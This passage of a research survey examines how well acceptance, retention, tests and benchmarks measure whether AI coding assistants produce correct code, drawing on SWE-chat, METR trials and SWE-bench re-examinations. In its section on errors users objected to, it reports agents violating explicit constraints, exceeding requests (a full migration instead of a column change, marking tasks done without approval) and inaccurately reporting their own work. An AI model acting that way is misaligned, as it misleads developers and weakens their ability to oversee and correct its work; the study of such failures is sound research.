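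The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. Its 12 inputs were seven numbers about the developer's recent history, four about the project, and the version of the code editor. None of them described the suggested code. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92% of the time. The editor version contributed most to the predictions, followed by the developer's past acceptance rate. The researchers think the editor version mattered because newer versions came with different underlying models.

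Developers can have a high past acceptance rate for good reasons. Some do routine work that the assistant handles well, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that satisfied users come to trust it more. But another developer may have the same rate because they check very little. Jiang and colleagues write that the most critical factor, whether the code matches the developer's intent, cannot be observed when the assistant generates the suggestion.

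They propose using the network as a filter, like the one Mozannar and colleagues built. Because this filter relies so heavily on a developer's history, it could show fewer suggestions to someone who rejects many because they check carefully, but would still show them all to someone who accepts nearly everything.

Employers have a similar problem when they decide what to measure. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than about half an hour a week, and more than 100 reported saving at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

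The researchers also interviewed 11 developers and managers about what a measure of productivity should include. They grouped the answers into six factors: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental effort, the speed and quality of completed tasks, ease of peer review, technical expertise, and a sense of owning the work. The last two take months or years to develop, and the researchers found little about them in earlier work on AI assistants.

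Some of the answers concern errors of meaning. One developer said they had to be very careful when copying a response because they might not notice another change in it. Another described junior developers who optimized code for the wrong things, so colleagues had to spend extra time fixing it. Chen and colleagues note that neither the acceptance rate nor the number of commits measures the time people spend completing or reviewing a task. A team could therefore have a high acceptance rate partly because it leaves the checking to reviewers.

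### How much agent code survives

Users of coding agents often don't accept code at a single moment, because they may ask for several rounds of changes before committing the result. Companies therefore rely more on retention. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness*, a post from the maker of a popular code editor, describes a "Keep Rate", which measures retention after fixed intervals. Retention has also become more prominent for code completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model produced 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

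Outside researchers can now measure retention too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who use the logging tool Entire.io and publish the logs with their code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Each session includes the user's requests and the agent's actions, and the researchers can link many sessions to the code the user finally committed.

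They replay the agent's edits in order, label every line that the agent wrote, and check which of these lines are in the commit. This gives two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its own rewriting

Coding efficiency was 59.4%, so about two in five of the lines that agents wrote did not reach a commit. The main reason was that users decided not to commit about 30% of all agent lines. Agents also replaced some of their own lines, typically after the user asked for something different. Excluding these replaced lines, the survival rate was 65.4%.

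Coding efficiency was only 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026. Agents may well have improved in five months, but the users and tools also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The two releases can't show how much of the increase came from better agents.

Both figures are probably too high for sessions overall, because a user who abandons everything the agent wrote never commits the log. They could be too low if users often rewrite the agent's code in another form, since the method counts only lines. The researchers examined 100 deletions of agent code by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so the method seems to classify most deletions correctly. The sample of developers is a larger limitation, because all of them work on public projects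 and chose to share their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### Better output or less scrutiny

Baumann and colleagues divide the sessions by who wrote the committed code. In 41% of sessions, which they call vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of it. In 34%, the user and the agent both contributed. In 25%, the user wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code.

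Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 55.9% when users and the agent wrote it together. The researchers suggest the rate may have been higher in the first case because the agent's output better matched what users wanted, or because users examined it less closely.

An invented example shows how different these readings are. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 lines in each case and that users keep every line that does what they want:

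| | Joint work | Agent writes nearly everything: better output | Agent writes nearly everything: less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lines | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong lines | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong lines the user removes | 440 | 352 | 350 |
| Lines kept | 560 | 648 | 650 |
| Share of kept lines that are wrong | 11% | 7% | 23% |

Under both readings, users keep about 65% of the lines. If the output is better, the catch rate stays at 88% and the share of kept lines that are wrong falls. If users check less, the catch rate drops to 70% and that share doubles. A company that saw retention rise from 56% to 65% could not tell from retention alone which had happened.

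Other evidence in SWE-chat gives some support to the second reading. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code before and after each commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for patterns known to cause security problems. Users kept the most agent code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for joint work (0.15). The rate was 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves.

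That is what one would expect if users were reading less, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because people may leave different kinds of projects to an agent, and those projects may offer more opportunities for such flaws. Across all the commits, one pattern in the settings for automated builds accounted for a third of the findings. A security flaw also differs from most errors of meaning because a scanner can find it without knowing what the user asked for. Still, these users kept flaws that few of them would have wanted.

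Users of Claude Code, however, objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of their prompts, whether or not it was writing nearly all the code. People who leave the writing to an agent evidently don't accept everything. But they can complain that a button doesn't work without having read any code. They could object just as often to what they see on the screen while missing more of the problems they would have to find by reading the code.

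*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects and found that programmers did not modify agent code sooner than human code. With each pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to be changed for the first time. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that agent code is disposable, but tracking code for longer still doesn't establish whether it is correct.

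A later analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), examines how much these results depend on measurement choices, such as what counts as a modification and whether to compare code within the same project. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 22 versions of the within-project comparison showed no difference from human code. But only 31 projects had both kinds of code, and the comparison could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more in either direction, so the result is not evidence that programmers keep Devin's code as long as their own.

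Even a perfect measurement of retention would combine code kept for different reasons. Programmers may leave a function alone because it works, because nobody has looked at it since, or because they don't understand it well enough to risk changing it. They also delete code that did exactly what they asked, for example after dropping the feature. Retention is most informative when it is low soon after the agent finishes, since users then clearly didn't want much of the agent's code. Interpreting high retention requires a separate check of the code people kept.

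### Errors that users objected to

In conversations with agents, users often say what was wrong, which a record of accepted suggestions doesn't show. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used these complaints to study how agents depart from what developers want. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies' data overlap. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

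The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent failed to follow an instruction or misunderstood what the developer meant, and the developer then corrected it or objected. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, in three steps:

1. The model read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.
2. It checked whether the quotations supported each claim. This removed almost half of the 29,896 candidates and left 16,118.
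3. It labelled each remaining episode by what went wrong, the cause, the damage and how it ended.

The second step was necessary because the model had often criticized an agent when the developer hadn't complained, or assumed that the agent had failed to do something that was only missing from the log.

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. In a separate check of 30 sessions, reviewers gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the episodes. The researchers also compared the model's labels with expert judgements of 100 episodes. Its labels matched theirs 84% of the time for the type of problem and 72% of the time for the cause, and the experts had also agreed with each other less often about causes than about types. The episode counts therefore seem fairly reliable, and the type labels seem more reliable than the cause labels.

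The most common types were:

| Type of problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| The agent misread the developer's intent | 26.95% |
| The agent reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| The code was faulty | 17.82% |

An episode can have more than one label, so the shares overlap.

In one case of misread intent, a developer was building a page of popular memes and asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed to add pagination but built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the user scrolls down. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent replied that this wasn't necessary, because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

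The code may have worked, and another developer might have been happy with it. It was an error of meaning because this developer apparently expected to move between pages. The error shows up in the log only because the developer asked about it. If they had seen more memes appear and moved on to another task, the code would have looked like a success.

Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the misread-intent episodes to requests that left out something important, as this one did. Other requests were clear enough, but the agent misinterpreted them. When a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent interpreted the question as an objection to landscape and changed the shape of the slides. The developer had wanted an explanation, and replied that the whole presentation should be in widescreen landscape.

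Violated constraints are usually less ambiguous, because the developer has said what the agent must or must not do. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the required approval. One developer asked an agent to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded the request into a full migration. An agent can violate such constraints even when the finished program passes every test, because the constraints concern how the agent works or how much it changes.

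Inaccurate reports can hide other errors. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check thoroughly whether a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried to add an IP address, the program failed because a database column was missing. Someone who relied on the report instead of testing the feature would have discovered the failure later.

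Only about 8.5% of the episodes damaged the code or another system, and nearly all of that damage was easy to reverse. In most of the others, the developer lost time or trust. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are inherently safe, because developers were stopping problems before they spread. Among the episodes that the logs showed were resolved, the agent corrected itself without an objection in only 3%. The episodes also include, by definition, only problems that somebody caught. Uncaught errors had more time to do damage, so they could be more harmful on average.

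### Errors that nobody mentioned

The study by Tang and colleagues has the most direct evidence of errors of meaning in ordinary programming, but it counts only the errors that developers mentioned. The researchers deliberately excluded cases in which a developer silently rejected the output or fixed it in the editor. The study also misses errors that developers never noticed, as did the interviews with AAC users.

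The 16,118 episodes therefore don't show what share of the errors developers caught. If developers objected to 90% of the errors, the same sessions contain about 1,800 more that they didn't object to; if they objected to half, the sessions contain about 16,000 more. The reviewers' score of 1.77 out of 2 doesn't indicate which is more likely, because it measures how well the method found errors that were visible in the conversation.

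Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents were improving quickly, so a real decline in errors is likely, but the number would also fall if developers came to trust agents more and checked less of their work. Inaccurate reports and violated constraints made up a growing share of episodes, and faulty code a shrinking share. This shift would occur if the code improved, but also if developers read less of it.

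Comparisons between tools have the same weakness. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes per 100 user messages when people worked with an agent in a code editor, and about 5 at the command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks. Faulty code accounted for 23% of the episodes in editors and 8% at the command line. The two groups used different agents for different work, which may explain much of the gap. People in an editor also have the code in front of them, so they may notice more of its faults.

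*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls this kind of error an invisible failure. Its annotation guide, written for a language model, defines a failure as visible if the user noticed and reacted to it, and invisible if not. After an invisible failure, the user may seem satisfied and even thank the AI. A conversation can contain both kinds, for example if the user corrects a factual error but doesn't see that the AI has dropped one of their requirements.

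A model that reads the whole conversation can find some invisible failures, such as an answer that covers only four of the five things the user asked for. A careful reader might also question the 30-day function after seeing "this month" in the request. But when a request fits both what the developer meant and what the agent built, as with pagination, a reader has little evidence of a failure until the developer complains.

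Automatic ratings can be high even when the user has missed an error. Baumann and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, to rate the success of each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. They instructed the judge to look for evidence that the code was correct, but also to give heavy weight to how the session ended and to treat thanks, approval or a move to the next task as signs of satisfaction. These are sensible signs of a satisfied user, but a user who hasn't noticed a wrong total will also say thanks and move on.

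If the software recorded code edits as well as messages, researchers could count the errors that people fix without comment. Checking a random sample of kept code with the developers, as for Teams A and B, would uncover errors that they can recognize on a second look, but not errors that reflect a misunderstanding they still have.

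## Experiments in which the right answer is known to the researchers

If researchers set the task themselves, they don't have to work out afterwards what the user meant. They can tell programmers what a function should do, then run the finished code against tests that the programmers haven't seen. They can also include a faulty suggestion among good ones and count how many people accept it. Either way, they can compare what people accept and believe with what is correct.

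A real assistant's own mistakes are realistic, but researchers can't control how many there are or who sees them. If researchers plant the errors instead, they can show every participant the same ones, which makes the catch rate easy to calculate. The wrong-acceptance share is then less informative, because it depends partly on how many errors they planted. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) uses both kinds of error in a programming class. The software adds small, realistic bugs to some of the AI's code, and the study analyses 6,071 student responses to buggy code, including code that the AI got wrong by itself.

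### Acceptance and finished work

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 243 people, most of them students, to complete as many short programming tasks as they could in 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others had either autocomplete or a chat window, running on one of seven language models. A task counted as complete when the code passed a set of hidden tests. The model did not see the task description unless the programmer typed it in, because the researchers wanted the description to represent the programmer's "hidden true intent".

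People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. The table compares them with people who used three families of models. The times and ratings cover both forms of assistance, while the acceptance rates are for autocomplete.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
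| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only as a chatbot, saved 60 seconds. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, possibly because the sessions were short. Assistance cut the time for data manipulation by 26% but increased the time for algorithmic puzzles by 11%.

Models with better benchmark scores generally helped people more, but not in proportion. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on a standard coding benchmark, and its users finished tasks 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

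Acceptance rates matched how helpful people found the models, but not how fast people worked. A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller one, although its users took 74 seconds longer per task. Copying from the chat window ranked the models in the same order. Users' comments suggest some reasons. Of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that suggestions lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b. CodeLlama-34b's chat answers also took about 10 seconds to arrive, compared with 5 for CodeLlama-7b.

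In this experiment, retention matched the time people actually took better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to still be in the code a minute later. GitHub's researchers had found that acceptance was the better match for perceived productivity.

Three models are too few to establish a general pattern. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The experiment is a good reason not to choose a model by acceptance alone, but it doesn't show that the worse model usually has the higher acceptance rate. People were also 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it, which may help explain Ansible Lightspeed's high acceptance rate.

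### Security and confidence

Hidden tests usually check whether code works, but working code can still do something its author would have ruled out, such as letting a stranger read private files. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and the other 14 worked without it. All 47 could search the web.

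In one task, a function had to open only files in the folder "/safedir". The assistant often wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../secrets" passes this check, even though the two dots lead back out of the folder. A programmer who tried a few normal file names would see nothing wrong.

The researchers read every answer and judged whether it was secure:

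| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a database entry | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among people with the assistant, those whose answers were insecure trusted it more than those whose answers were secure. The assistant gave one participant message-signing code that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing import, wrote tests, saw the code pass them and submitted it.

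The effect on security is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests, because only 14 people worked without the assistant. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The assistant was also primitive by current standards, and sometimes answered in JavaScript when people wanted C.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer assistants on different tasks, and neither found that AI made code significantly less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built part of a website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample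 size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. One of the tasks required the program to connect securely to a server. A common mistake is to accept any certificate the server presents. The program then connects to the real server, but it would also connect to an impostor. Copilot helped the developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security.

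Many of the developers did not realize that their code was insecure, although they knew the researchers would assess security. Only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Perry and colleagues' concern about false confidence therefore still seems justified, even though the newer studies don't support the claim that assistants make code less secure. Part of that concern also applies without an assistant, since programmers can overlook flaws in code they wrote themselves.

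### Time saved and time people thought they had saved

Researchers can also check people's beliefs about how much time an assistant saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks the developers completed, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

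The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes on average, while the developers' later estimate implies 48. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they were not simply bad at judging tasks.

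Part of the extra time went on reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, which took about 9% of the developers' time. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. These projects have strict standards, and other developers usually review each change, so many errors that might have gone unnoticed elsewhere would instead have added to the time spent here.

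The slowdown result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

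The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. These choices removed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Other developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

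Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The first result may therefore also have understated the benefits. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that everyone completes, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but might deter even more of them from taking part.

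Surveys avoid these difficulties but depend on people's impressions. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. People may use AI to quickly build things they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

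### Validating a metric against people's impressions

These results bear on GitHub's defence of the acceptance rate, which rests on a correlation of 0.24 between that rate and perceived productivity. Developers may misjudge their time savings by different amounts, and may be most wrong about the assistants whose suggestions they like, which could distort the correlation. If every developer overestimated their savings by 40 percentage points, the correlation would be the same, because the ones who saved most would still report the largest savings.

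Correlations don't simply pass from one measure to the next. Let a be the correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity, and b the correlation between perceived and actual productivity. The correlation between acceptance and actual productivity must then lie in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.24 and b = 0.5, the correlation between acceptance and actual productivity could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.96. To guarantee that it is positive, perceived productivity would have to correlate with actual productivity at more than 0.97. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but researchers have to measure it directly. In RealHumanEval, where researchers could do this, ranking the two CodeLlama models by acceptance put them in the wrong order.

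Unnoticed errors make the problem worse, because programmers can report the time they saved but not the time somebody else later loses to a mistake they missed. Companies can reasonably use perceived productivity to learn whether people like a tool, which affects whether they keep using it, but they need other evidence about whether its output is right.

### When wrong code is still useful

Code that fails its tests can still save time. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) showed 49 professional programmers short tasks, each with its tests, a correct solution and an AI model's solution. The programmers judged whether the two solutions did the same thing, how useful the AI's version would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix.

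Of the 213 AI solutions that failed the tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. One, meant to count the even and odd digits in a number, needed only a small correction to handle negative numbers. Of the 77 solutions that passed, they rated all but two as at least somewhat useful. Usefulness correlated more strongly with how easy the code was to fix (0.94) than with how accurate the programmers thought it was (0.87).

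Dibia and colleagues therefore propose a score that gives partial credit to near misses. A solution that passes the tests scores 1. One that fails gets a score for how closely its text resembles the correct solution, based on edit distance. The new score correlated with usefulness at about 0.70, compared with about 0.61 for passing the tests alone. (The 42% is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many problems where the tests and the similarity score disagreed.)

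The programmers' judgement makes sense for their task, because they had the correct solution in front of them and could see what was wrong and how to fix it. In ordinary work, a programmer first has to discover that there is an error. The 30-day function differs from the calendar-month version in part of one line, so its similarity score would be above 0.8. Someone who knows about the mistake can fix it in seconds, but it may waste hours of work if nobody does.

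Suppose a function takes 10 minutes to write and the assistant's faulty version takes 2 minutes to fix. A programmer who knows about the fault saves 8 minutes. If missing the fault wastes 60 minutes later and the programmer has an even chance of noticing it, the average result is a loss of 21 minutes, before counting any time spent checking. In this example, the faulty version saves time on average only if the programmer notices the fault more than 86% of the time.

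Valuing wrong code by the effort it saves is therefore sound when the user knows it is a draft and something will reliably expose the fault before anyone depends on it. A good set of tests can do this, and a compiler can for some kinds of error. The same reasoning applies when an AAC user knowingly chooses a near match and can correct any misunderstanding in the next sentence. It doesn't justify crediting near misses that users are likely to take for finished work.

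### Planted errors

Experiments with planted errors can show how likely people are to notice them. Jost and colleagues describe one by Oh and colleagues in which 30 professional developers used a coding tool. Some had a version that had been poisoned to suggest insecure code, and they were more likely to write insecure code.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) comes closer to giving a catch rate. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it, such as that a total is never negative. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions. They identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases.

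If programmers accepted the assertions they judged correct, these two figures would be h and c in the earlier formulas. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they would accept 69% of its assertions, and 15% of those accepted would be wrong. With an assistant that is right half the time, they would still accept 63%, but 41% of those would be wrong. The acceptance rate would fall by about a tenth, while the share of accepted assertions that were wrong would nearly triple. Real programmers might become more suspicious of the worse assistant, which would narrow the gap.

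Expertise reduces the errors that follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

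Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task more like assisted writing. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
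- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the errors planted in four of 18 draft replies. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, and only one doctor corrected all four. If each doctor sent all 18 replies, about 15% of the messages they sent still contained a planted error. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

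Some misses may not have been errors of meaning. A doctor who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed may have sent exactly what they meant to say. But a doctor who had recognized the signs of a blood clot is very unlikely to have chosen to leave them out. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the same signs when writing the reply themselves.

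The catch rate could be higher or lower in a real clinic. Doctors may read more carefully when a real patient will act on the reply. On the other hand, only 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors, and Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 correct drafts were enough to make the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors using a better system with rarer errors could catch a smaller share of them, although fewer errors might still reach patients.

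*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports somewhat reassuring results from trials in working clinics, where clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. But editing is only weak evidence that someone has caught the errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 doctors missed each error but no more than 9 sent the draft unedited, so at least four doctors edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

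## Re-examining code that passed its tests or was merged

Programmers can also run code against tests, which check the hundredth suggestion the same way as the first. But wrong code can still pass, as with the 30-day function. Several research teams have re-examined code that passed its tests, and others have tracked how often people had to fix code after it was merged.

### How a benchmark accepts code

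SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents, built from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved with a pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark turns the issue into a pass or a fail:

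1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests.
3. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. These check whether the patch resolves the issue.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
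5. The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test.

To remove unclear or unfair tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified.

A patch that passes the tests is in effect accepted automatically, because nobody has to read it. If the tests replace the programmers in the formulas for Teams A and B, h is the share of correct patches that pass, c is the share of wrong patches that fail, and the benchmark score is the acceptance rate.

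### Maintainers' verdicts on passing code

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches addressed 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and did not know which patches came from AI. They had no access to the projects' automated tests, but METR told them that the patches had passed.

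Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, they would have rejected somewhat under half of the passing patches.

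The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap may also depend heavily on who reviews the changes. METR found an adjusted gap of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing.

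The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not correctly resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something unrelated. "Code quality" covered problems such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Core functionality failures are errors of meaning, because the code doesn't do what the project asked for. Breaking other code usually is too, since any maintainer would have ruled it out if asked. A patch rejected for code quality can still do exactly what the maintainer wanted.

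The 24-point gap combines all these reasons, so it overstates how many passing patches contained errors of meaning. The mix of reasons also varied by model. The maintainers merged many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more functional failures among those that had passed the tests. With Claude 4 Opus, more patches passed the tests but fell short only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality. However, the maintainers could not run the tests themselves and may have missed some functional errors.

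METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code. Each model had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise a pull request after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality complaints. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The gap seemed to widen as models improved, but this trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

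The difference can greatly affect forecasts. METR often summarizes a model's ability as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, METR estimated about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. Someone who used the 50-minute figure to decide what to delegate would have expected too much, at least from a single unrevised attempt.

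### Tests written to expose differences

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches that three agents produced for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They assessed whether the patches behaved correctly, not their style.

The researchers began with a simple flaw in the benchmark, which runs only the test files changed in the developers' fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed at least one test that the developers' own patch passed.

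They then looked for errors that even the full set of tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch, the developers' patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

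A difference isn't necessarily an error, because there can be several good ways to resolve an issue. The researchers therefore inspected a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: broke something that had worked before | 11 |
| Incorrect: resolved only part of the issue | 6 |
| Incorrect: added an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
| Incorrect: contained a plain coding mistake | 2 |
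| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the 11 patches that broke something was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy raises an error when a point has imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also raised the error for ordinary coordinates. The agent's patch turned the check off in that mode, which made ordinary points work, as the issue had asked, but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The developers' patch corrected the check instead.

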